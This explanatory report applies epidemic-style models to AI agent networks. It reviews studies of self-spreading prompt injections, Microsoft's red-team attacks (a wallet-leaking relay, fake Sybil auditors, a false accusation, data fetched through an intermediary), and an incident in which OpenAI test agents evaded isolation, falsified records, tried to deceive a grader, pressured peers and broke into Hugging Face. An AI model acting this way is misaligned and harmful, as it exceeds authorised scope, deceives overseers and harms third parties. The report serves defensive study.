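Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many others each infected agent infects before somebody isolates it. In a simple model, this number is

R = c × p × D,

where c is the number of uninfected agents it contacts per hour, p is the probability that a contact becomes infected, and D is the number of hours until quarantine.

Suppose an infected agent makes ten contacts an hour (c = 10) and each has a 30 per cent chance of passing on the infection (p = 0.3). If quarantine takes an hour, R is 3, so one infected agent leads on average to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If it takes 15 minutes, R is 0.75 and the outbreak dies out after an average of four cases, including the first. The threshold, R = 1, is 20 minutes. In the *AgentWorm* trials, the first attempt succeeded in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the model. At ten contacts an hour, those two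 rates would put the threshold at about 27 and 10 minutes respectively.

These times apply to each infected agent and are counted from the moment it can infect others. The delay before anyone notices the outbreak also matters, because with c = 10, p = 0.3 and no quarantine, the number of infected agents in a large network would reach about 20 after one hour and 400 after two.

The model so far assumes that the network catches every case. Suppose it isolates 90 per cent of infected agents after 15 minutes, but the other 10 per cent escape notice and stay active for four hours. Then

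R = 3 × (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4) ≈ 1.9,

and the outbreak grows. The few missed agents contribute 1.2 to this total, while the many caught ones contribute only about 0.7. Even if the network isolated the caught agents instantly, R would still be 1.2.

| Caught agents isolated after | Share of infected agents missed | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 3.0 |
| 15 minutes | 0% | 0.75 |
| 15 minutes | 10% | 1.9 |
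| 5 minutes | 10% | 1.4 |
| Immediately | 10% | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes | 2% | 0.98 |

Missing an infected agent matters more here than isolating one slowly, because a missed agent is active 16 times as long as a caught one. The network would have to miss fewer than about 2.2 per cent of infected agents, or find the missed ones within about 65 minutes, to bring R below 1 without isolating the caught ones any faster. The better detectors achieved a recall of about 90 per cent in small groups, which isn't enough. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more infected agents, but it would also isolate more honest ones.

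The calculation may still underestimate the spread, because it assumes that misses are random. A detector that misses a wording in one agent will probably miss it in the next. If one version of the message is never detected, all its carriers stay active for four hours and R for that version is 12. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that messages change over long chains in ways that help them spread, so undetected versions could become more common.

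Isolating the agent may not end its influence either. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections trace back to it. Resetting an assistant's memory doesn't help for long if the assistant then reads another infected file. D should therefore run until the last infectious copy is out of circulation, which may be long after the agent that wrote it is gone.

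Zhang and colleagues made a similar projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent deals with five others per cycle, so an infected agent infects 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle, depending on the model. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, 95 to 97 per cent of agents are infected in the long run. If they clean half, the share is 37 to 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot contain the outbreak. By their formula, though, the outbreak would die out if owners cleaned more than 67 to 81 per cent of infected agents per cycle. That would be hard to achieve with many independent owners, and the result depends heavily on the assumed five contacts.

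### What hubs change

The projection also assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts. In a real network, a few agents, such as one that runs a popular service, may have far more. These hubs spread a message to more agents and are also more likely to receive it.

Suppose 10 per cent of agents have 55 contacts an hour and the rest have 5. The average is still 10. But hubs account for 5.5 of those 10, so 55 per cent of all contacts involve a hub at the receiving end. The average newly infected agent therefore has

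0.55 × 55 + 0.45 × 5 = 32.5

contacts an hour. With p = 0.3 and quarantine after 15 minutes, R is about 2.4 instead of 0.75. The same quarantine that would stop an outbreak in an even network fails in this one.

Transmission was similarly concentrated in the larger runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others and the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. Outbreaks in such a network may die out several times before one reaches a hub and spreads widely, so a series of harmless incidents is weak evidence that the network is safe.

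Defenders can also concentrate their effort on hubs. In the example, making only the hubs immune would reduce R from 2.4 to about 0.17. Screening what hubs read and send is probably better than cutting them off, since many honest agents depend on them, just as many Mastodon users depend on mastodon.social. But in a decentralized network, each hub's owner would have to agree to the screening, and possibly nobody knows which agents are hubs.

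### Limits on hops and rate

A rate limit lowers c. In the example with 10 per cent missed cases and no hubs, R falls below 1 if agents may contact at most five others an hour. The limit also works on infected agents that detection misses, because it applies to every agent and requires no detector. However, it slows honest agents too, and it doesn't limit how many people open a file that an infected agent has already shared.

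A hop limit makes agents reject a message that has passed through too many other agents. With R = 3 and a limit of three hops, one infected agent leads to at most 39 more on average (3 + 9 + 27). Hops are hard to count, because an agent that saves an instruction and later includes it in a new message restarts the count at zero. The signed record from Laws and colleagues numbers the steps within a task, but it wouldn't connect that task with an unrelated one a week later.

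Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) recommends both limits but doesn't test them. Rate limits might help, since in the paper's six-agent experiment a self-spreading message stopped circulating only when the agents reached their limits on actions.

### Cutting links

When Zha and Wang disabled messaging for one agent program, the instruction could no longer spread, although it stayed in the infected agent's files. With file writes blocked, the agent could pass the instruction on but not store it. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed most of the links between agents, so that the first infected agent could reach only one member of the team, which then had to infect the others. The message spread much less, though it still got through in some trials.

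Owners can cut links more selectively. The server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would be useless if assistants could upload files only to approved addresses. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a program that checks, before an assistant saves an instruction, whether it came from somebody other than the user. The program flagged all infected memories from the paper's main attack and 4 of 24 harmless ones.

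Zha and Wang propose a stricter rule. An agent may not reload a file that untrusted text has entered. An agent that has read untrusted text may not message other agents until a separate check has cleared the text. The rule blocked all of their own attacks. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures. The rule would be awkward for the four firms, because D's job is to read what C sends and then pass on a report.

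### Warnings that spread too

A warning can make agents immune, but only if it reaches them before the infection does. It can travel along the same links as the infection. With R = 1.9, the outbreak stops growing once about 47 per cent of agents, chosen at random, are immune.

In one test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had developed specifically to overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to delete the message and guard against it in future. Microsoft Research also saw agents spread warnings unprompted and others become more resistant.

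Warnings did much less against the attack in *AgentWorm*. Across four models, general advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 55 per cent, and an explicit rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request reduced it to 37 per cent. When the rule and the malicious instruction were in the same file, models often gave them equal weight and followed the more concrete one. If an explicit rule reduced p by the same proportion in the example, R would fall from 1.9 to about 1.1, so the outbreak would slow but continue.

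Attackers can also send false warnings, for example to make agents cut off an honest competitor or install a harmful "repair". Agents that act on every warning they receive are vulnerable to the same kind of message they are trying to stop. Signatures would show who issued a warning but not whether it is true.

### A mixture of models

A network that runs different models should be harder to infect because some models will reject the messages. If 30 per cent of agents were immune, R would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. Papadopoulos and colleagues found large differences in how easily models were infected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the messages that asked agents to perform an action, even when the researchers planted them in its instructions, and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so an owner can't infer resistance from general capability.

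Diversity offers less protection if one attack works on many models. All five models in *AgentWorm* were vulnerable, and the attack spread through infected packages in 53 per cent of trials even with the most resistant model. Different agent software didn't stop Zha and Wang's attack either. Each run in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model and an attack tailored to it, so the runs don't show how well such an attack would spread in a mixed network.

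### A protection that nobody switched on

The most effective protection in *AgentWorm* was a sandbox, a closed environment that discards any changes to the agent's configuration at the end of a session. With the sandbox on, no agent stayed infected. A ban on unapproved commands prevented the harmful actions, but 70 per cent of agents still passed the instruction on. Such an agent does no visible damage on its owner's computer, so the owner has little reason to look for an infection, and the agent may keep infecting others for a long time.

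OpenClaw already includes both protections. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 configurations that owners had used and later published, and none had either protection turned on. In a decentralized network, each owner decides alone whether to turn them on, although much of the benefit goes to other agents that the owner's agent would otherwise have infected.

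## Microsoft's test network of more than 100 agents

A company that runs the platform where agents meet can impose protections on all of them at once. Microsoft had such a platform for internal use, and more than 100 agents had been interacting there for weeks. Microsoft Research attacked them to find weaknesses that tests of single agents miss, and published the results in April 2026.

Each agent acted for a particular person and kept a memory of its earlier work. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without waiting for instructions. The agents ran OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. They posted in a public forum, sent each other direct messages, scheduled meetings, made payments and traded goods in a marketplace.

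Agents voted on what others wrote in the forum, and an agent with a low score lost access to some of the platform's tools. Peers could therefore partly isolate a rogue agent without asking Microsoft. The platform also made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited how often they could use tools.

### A relay game that leaked wallet data

The attacker sent one agent a message that described a game. The agent was to look up its owner's private wallet data, send it to the attacker, pick another agent from the platform's directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It caused more than 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for.

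The limits took effect only after every agent had leaked its data. Peer votes didn't help because the message travelled in direct messages that other agents couldn't see. Cutting off the first agent would have worked only before it forwarded the message. After that, nobody could predict the route because each agent chose the next recipient itself.

### An accusation against an innocent agent

In another test, the attacker got an agent called Bob to post a false claim that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add comments that seemed to confirm it. More agents saw the post, took it seriously and joined in. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a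 vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

In the test, the network's means of isolating a rogue agent worked against an honest one. The accuser received upvotes, while the agent that objected was downvoted and could have lost access to tools if this had continued. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether that agent or Charlie lost access. The 30-minute delay offers little protection against this kind of campaign, which needs only one post and many comments.

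If a network automatically suspended any agent that 20 others accused, an attacker could easily abuse the rule in this way, because many accusations can come from one source, as with copied blocklists on Mastodon. In this case the attacker chose which honest agent to target, whereas detectors flag honest agents by mistake.

Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread pointed to it, so an investigation that started from the public record would have blamed Bob. If the network had then cut Bob off, it would have isolated a second agent that the attacker had only used.

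One remedy is to require evidence that others can check, as PeerReview does. An agent that accuses Charlie of probing for permissions would have to attach a request that Charlie signed. This would have stopped the invented evidence, but it would also keep honest agents from reporting suspicions they can't prove. A network could let them ask for an investigation without letting their suspicions affect anyone's score.

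### Three auditors who vouched for one another

Cautious agents look for confirmation before they act. The attacker exploited this by registering three agents under false, official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each agent wrote to the victim about a nonexistent audit, using different wording and at a slightly different time. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the request, so a victim that checked with them would be asking the attacker.

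Many agents complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with a report that named five agents it had talked to privately, summarised each conversation and gave times and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its standing instructions, so the attacker could also influence its later work. A third claimed it had already completed the verification, although the system logs contained no sign of this.

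This Sybil attack used only three agents among more than 100, far below the one-third that solutions to the Byzantine generals problem can tolerate. It succeeded because the attacker decided whom the victim would ask, so the attacker did not need to outvote anyone. Likewise, D gains nothing by checking C's revenue figure with two agents that C recommends.

Asking a random peer would not have been much better, since an honest stranger cannot know whether an audit is real. The victim needed a source it had reason to trust before the messages arrived, such as its owner or a signed list of auditors from the platform's operator. A decentralized network may have no operator to publish such a list. Each owner would then have to decide beforehand who may request information from their agent.

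Some agents did refuse. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the messages "social engineering by consensus".

### Private data fetched through an unwitting intermediary

In the last attack, one agent held sensitive information about its owner, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker told a second agent that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask the first agent about its set-up and report back. The attacker never wrote to the first agent.

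The intermediary introduced itself to the target in a friendly tone and wrote its own questionnaire, which was more convincing than the attacker's original instruction. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four pieces of information, and the intermediary passed them to the attacker without its own owner or the target's owner knowing.

If the target's owner discovered the leak, the target agent's messages would identify only the intermediary. Peers who relied on those messages would cut off the intermediary, and the attacker could recruit another. The intermediary's own messages contain the link to the attacker. Microsoft could have found that link by tracing messages across the platform, but in a network with many owners, the intermediary's owner would have to open its private records.

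Signatures alone would not solve this. The signed record from Laws and colleagues links only messages within one task, and the intermediary's questionnaire would start a separate record. To link the two records, agents would have to attach the request that prompted their message, and attackers would look for agents that didn't.

Microsoft Research saw similar behaviour elsewhere on the platform. Some agents sent summaries of other agents' private messages to the attacker, and some forwarded false security alerts to their owners.

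### Agents that began to warn others

A few agents became more cautious although nobody had told them to watch for attacks. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, though it had been instructed only to protect its owner's private data. Another responded to the discussion of the attacks by writing a privacy manifesto that became a top post in the forum. Agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had succeeded before, and new agents adopted the advice before anyone had attacked them.

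This is the best evidence from the platform that peers can improve a network's defences. No administrator had to approve the manifesto, and it could help agents whose owners had never heard of the attacks. It also helped against attackers that nobody had identified, which a blocklist cannot do.

However, the manifesto spread through the same forum and votes as the accusation against Charlie. Agents vote for what they like, whether or not it is true. Advice on how to behave is probably safer to spread than accusations. If agents wrongly adopt a rule against sharing wallet data with strangers, they may lose some business, but a false accusation can exclude an honest agent.

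Harmful habits can also spread among agents. *Got a Secret?* (2026) simulated agents in an online community. In an extreme case, one agent revealed sensitive personal information in 27 of 29 contributions after reading other posts that treated such disclosures as normal.

### What the Microsoft study did not measure

Microsoft Research reports that "many" agents believed the false auditors and that "a subset" resisted, but gives no numbers. It also doesn't say how many times the researchers repeated each test or which models were more resistant. The tests therefore show that these attacks can work, but not how often they would.

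The evidence for the manifesto's effect is weaker still. The researchers had no comparison group of similar agents that never saw it. Agents that refused an attack the second time might have remembered the first, and new agents might have refused anyway. The repeated wording suggests that the manifesto had some influence, though an agent can borrow a phrase to explain a refusal it would have made regardless. Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks and the defences.

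Microsoft was also the platform's only operator, so it could keep a record of every message, even though the agents worked for different people. Agents on a company's internal platform may also have good reason to trust each other, so agents that expect to meet strangers might be more careful, but strangers are more likely to attack.

Several of the proposed safeguards need such an operator to watch the whole network for unusual patterns, trace messages from agent to agent and quarantine suspected outbreaks. Individual owners can adopt other safeguards, such as telling their agents to require a reason for each request and not to believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it. Developers could train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted.

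### Six agents and twenty researchers

A smaller live test includes a detailed example of one agent warning another. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, had their own e-mail accounts and memories, and could access Discord chat servers. The team aimed to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often the agents fail.

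One researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When their owner later reminded them to check their e-mail, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Although nobody had told the agents to compare their experiences, Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. The researcher had started with a legitimate conversation, then asked for lists of files, and then for some to be moved. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from her.

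Unlike the accusation against Charlie, Doug's warning described events that Mira could check against its own experience. But Doug and Mira had the same owner, and agents of competing firms might not tell each other what strangers have asked them to do.

The same pair shows why agreement between agents can be misleading. Both received an e-mail from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it, and each treated the other's refusal as confirmation. However, they had checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and relied on the same account, so the second agent's agreement added little.

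In other tests, researchers exploited the agents' ability to act on warnings. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for a chat server and to store a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added a list of banned members and their alleged offences. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed people from the server, including researchers in the study. The constitution also declared a "security test day" on which Ash should get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried to do so. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

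Microsoft's agents could only lower each other's scores, but Ash could expel members itself. An agent with this power can expel a rogue agent quickly, but anyone who can rewrite its rules also controls whom it expels. A signed list that only the owner can change would have prevented this attack.

After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, made a false accusation against a man, and told Ash to spread it as widely as possible. Ash e-mailed it to all its contacts. In a different test, an agent refused to broadcast a fake system update that contained hidden instructions for other agents. It decoded the instructions and recognised them as an attempt to steal data. The accusation contained no code and appeared to come from somebody Ash was supposed to obey, which may be why Ash spread it.

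Another test shows that an agent may forget whom it has decided not to trust. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion. It accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. A quarantine that exists in only one conversation is therefore easy to escape. The software around the agent has to store the blocked account's number and apply the block in every channel.

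False accusations can also arise without an attacker. Ash once disabled its own e-mail program because a researcher had asked it to delete a message containing a made-up password. Ash wrote about this on Moltbook, and another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researcher whose password it was had approved the deletion, and the message was still on the e-mail provider's server. The other agent had apparently relied on a misleading account of an event it hadn't seen.

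### Warnings and votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is closer to an open network, since agents with many owners can join. However, one company runs the site. People can also post through agent accounts, so some of the warnings there may come from humans.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that agents were more likely to leave cautionary comments on posts with instructions than on other posts. They classified posts and comments by keyword, so a word such as "run" or "must" could mark a post as an instruction, and "unsafe" or "risky" could mark a comment as a caution. The study doesn't establish whether the instructions were dangerous or whether any agent followed them.

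Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked more specifically at replies to attacks, which they also identified by searching for patterns in the text. Of these replies, 7.5 per cent warned against or reported the attack, 4.9 per cent complied with it and 17 per cent discussed it as a philosophical question. Attack posts received an average of eight comments, including about 0.6 warnings and 0.4 compliant replies, so many attacks must have received no warning. Attack posts also had average scores about six times as high as other posts, so the votes made attacks more visible.

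When advertisements for a digital token flooded the site, agents complained, but complaining did not give them the power to remove the messages. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages creating or trading the token made up 57 per cent of more than a million posts in the site's first month, and 96 per cent of posts on 9 February 2026. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. Of the 30 affected communities that discussed the flood, 21 complained.

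Most agents on Moltbook didn't use their power to vote. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million comments for *Form Without Function* and found that only 1,084, or 0.016 per cent, had received a downvote. In Microsoft's test, agents downvoted an honest dissenter. A network that isolates members with low scores would catch almost nobody if its agents voted as rarely as those on Moltbook, and might isolate the wrong agents if they voted like those in Microsoft's test.

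A few actors can also overwhelm such a system. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 1.48 per cent of 228,684 Moltbook posts as explicitly malicious, such as posts that tried to steal passwords or get agents to install untrustworthy software. It also found coordinated campaigns that produced up to about 5,000 posts in a minute. Zhang, Mei and their co-authors found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or similar names, in 13.7 per cent of agents.

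Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after the site changed the instruction files that agents regularly download. Rate limits and content filters worked immediately, but agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist they carry out at each visit. Owners who want their agents to report suspicious messages may therefore have more success if they make reporting a required step than if they encourage vigilance. This would produce more reports, but somebody would still have to check whether they are true.

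## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Agents that notice a peer misbehaving can restrain it only if they object to the misbehaviour. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems together, and nearly all the agents in contact with them at the start of the attack joined in. Hugging Face cut the intruders off without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI realised a week later that they were its own.

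OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden text. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and falsified some of the records of their own actions.

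The table combines the investigators' account with OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using such notes as a message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
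| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI investigates, replaces the affected system, which erases the messages, and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others join them |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
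| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and stops the tests |

### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of bounds

Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness. Many tasks could not be solved this way, because the weakness did not lead to the hidden text. The agents on the board soon found another way to work out the answers, but they believed that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Much of their joint work went into deceiving this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the grader worked.

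The investigators used a language model to label why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, based on the agents' reasoning. Each agent could have several reasons. The model labeled 97 as wanting to learn about the grader or gain access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts, 66 as interested in credentials or systems that the group could share, 25 as assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

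The agents wrongly believed that the grader would check how they got their answers, an idea they had taken from a published paper about ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages but apparently never corrected the mistake. This correlated failure made the attack pointless even from the agents' point of view.

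The agents understood that they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also pressured one another. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own task, so coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent reasoned that its gut was against running the experiment but that fairness to the others required it, and it seems to have gone ahead.

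Training may have encouraged this loyalty. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents also collaborated through improvised channels, and the training process rewarded them for it. When agents on unrelated tasks found one another in July, they may have behaved as they would in an authorised team.

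### How many agents held back

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. The investigators did not count refusals, and some of the remaining agents, at most 53, may have been busy with something else or close to the end of their allotted work.

Many of the 500 or so board members that never attacked Hugging Face had probably finished before the attack or arrived as it was ending, so they can't all be counted as objectors. If at most 53 of them had been on the board for four hours when the attack began, nearly 450 had not. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board aren't evidence of restraint either, since most may never have found it.

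Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that came across malicious datasets, which another agent had probably uploaded to Hugging Face, recognised them as part of an attack and chose to keep away entirely. They do not describe it trying to warn the other agents. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to because of the ethical risks, but it continued to explore Hugging Face's systems with credentials it had no right to use.

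In a third case, one agent restrained another. An agent had found a way to send e-mail from a hacked account and considered asking the owner of a restricted dataset for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), so it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first accepted the decision: "Clear VETO, do not email."

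The agent that vetoed deceiving a researcher used the name 38148C. An agent named 38148c had found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful attack on the company's servers. Names on the board usually belonged to a single agent, so these were probably the same agent. An agent may therefore firmly refuse to do one kind of harm and still cause a greater one.

A search of all 1,300 or so transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another asked itself, "We can notify? No user." Agents that saw no way to reach a person did not look for one. Some raised the matter on the board instead, and one called there for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log. On Microsoft's platform, a few agents had started to warn others without being told to, but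 not all the peers they warned were taking part in the misconduct.

These counts are uncertain. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them on purpose. Quiet refusals are also easy to overlook, because an agent that just goes back to its own task leaves little evidence that it refused.

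OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some figures. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge considering how their wording might affect other companies' willingness to allow such investigations.

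### What HOLD, VETO and STOP were for

The veto on the e-mail was an unusual use of a common procedure. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and named an "owner" for each piece of shared work, so that hundreds of them could use the same files and systems without interfering with each other. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, but neither word concerned whether the work was allowed.

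In one case, an agent owned a file that its team needed as part of an attempt to cheat on the test. The file disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, then announced a countdown during which others could veto the replacement. Nobody did, so it restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

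The rules did not always work so well. One agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for an answer. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a HOLD. The group's rules had also replaced the ones the agents started with. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service concluded that it was free to see what they opened, because the board had no HOLD against using them outside Hugging Face.

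By 13 July, the agents were also signing messages. One had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action, and others considered deliberate impersonation a risk. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in total. Signatures let the group establish which agent had approved a plan, as they would in an honest network, but did not make the plans acceptable. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

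Agents could also warn one another quickly when they cared about the outcome. When an agent tried a risky way to reset its own system and did not come back, others warned everyone within ten minutes not to repeat the test, and they became much more cautious. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the correct answers to their own tasks, since the imaginary grader might disqualify them. The board therefore had most of what peers need to counteract a rogue agent, including warnings, vetoes and ways to attribute messages, but the agents used these to protect the group's project and only rarely to protect anyone outside it.

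### Seeing peers break a rule, and hearing them argue for it

After one agent showed on 11 July that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. By then, agents could see both that the attack worked and that others were joining, so it's impossible to tell from the incident how much each contributed to the rise.

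Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that isolated the influence of peers. An agent in a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates, which the researchers had written beforehand. The researchers adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule in about half of the runs, then repeated it hundreds of times with different messages.

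In the main test, teammates first agreed with the rule. Some then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking the agent to do the same. The table shows how often the agent opened the folder.

| What teammates did | Agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| *Main test* | |
| None reversed | 44% |
| Four reversed | 74% |
| Eight reversed | 98% |
| *Separate test of arguments* | |
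| No argument | 33% |
| Asked it to return a favour | 17% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 9% |

Directly urging the agent to break the rule made it more likely to obey. When a teammate framed the choice as one of costs and benefits, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". But in the same series, a single teammate's silent change of mind raised the rate of rule-breaking from 33 to 48 per cent. Laurmaa suggests that the agent recognises an argument as pressure, but may take a reversal by someone who had agreed with the rule as a sign of new information.

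The results suggest how misconduct could spread through a whole team. In a team of ten such agents, about four would break the rule without any example to follow. If the others saw this and reacted as the tested agent did, the expected number would rise to about seven. That is close to eight, the number at which the tested agent broke the rule 98 per cent of the time. Nearly the whole team would then break a rule that most of its members would have kept working alone. The estimate is rough because real agents would not all announce their support for the rule before breaking it.

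The agent never mentioned a teammate in the more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, so its own account would not have revealed the cause. It gave no explanation for about 90 per cent of these violations, and for the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. The labels for the 100 agents that attacked Hugging Face also depend on the agents' stated reasons, so they may understate peer influence.

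A detector could instead look for patterns across agents. Laurmaa recommends a review whenever several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time, even if each message looks harmless. That rule would have fit the events of 11 July, when hundreds of agents turned to the same forbidden target within hours. But someone has to be able to read messages from many agents, and in a decentralized network that may require several owners to cooperate.

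The experiment tested a single model, which Laurmaa doesn't name, and Check Point sells software to control such agents. The researchers also chose a task on which the agent was undecided. An agent that almost never breaks a rule alone might resist eight teammates much better. The article reports no test in which a teammate defended the rule after others had broken it. In Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, which Laurmaa cites, people followed a wrong majority less often if they had an ally. If agents behave similarly, one open objection on OpenAI's board might have influenced the other agents more than several quiet refusals.

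### One owner and two models

OpenAI's agents were a poor sample of the peers an agent would meet in a decentralized network. They all belonged to one company, and about 95 per cent of those in the attack ran the same internal research model, while the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. When one agent decided the attack was worthwhile, a peer running the same model was likely to find the same reasoning convincing.

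The second model did not act as a check. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated another agent's attack and ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, while others copied data from private datasets. But OpenAI developed both models, so their behavior is little evidence of how an agent from another developer, working for another owner, would have responded.

The board also attracted mainly the agents with the most reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. A network in which most agents can do their jobs honestly might have more members willing to object.

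OpenAI had also removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave a model the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents use, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. Deployed agents may therefore behave much better than those in July, but OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and an attacker would not use the safeguards.

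The incident shows that more than a thousand agents can fail to restrain one another even when many of them recognise a violation, but it doesn't establish how often peers with different owners, models and jobs would fail.

### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

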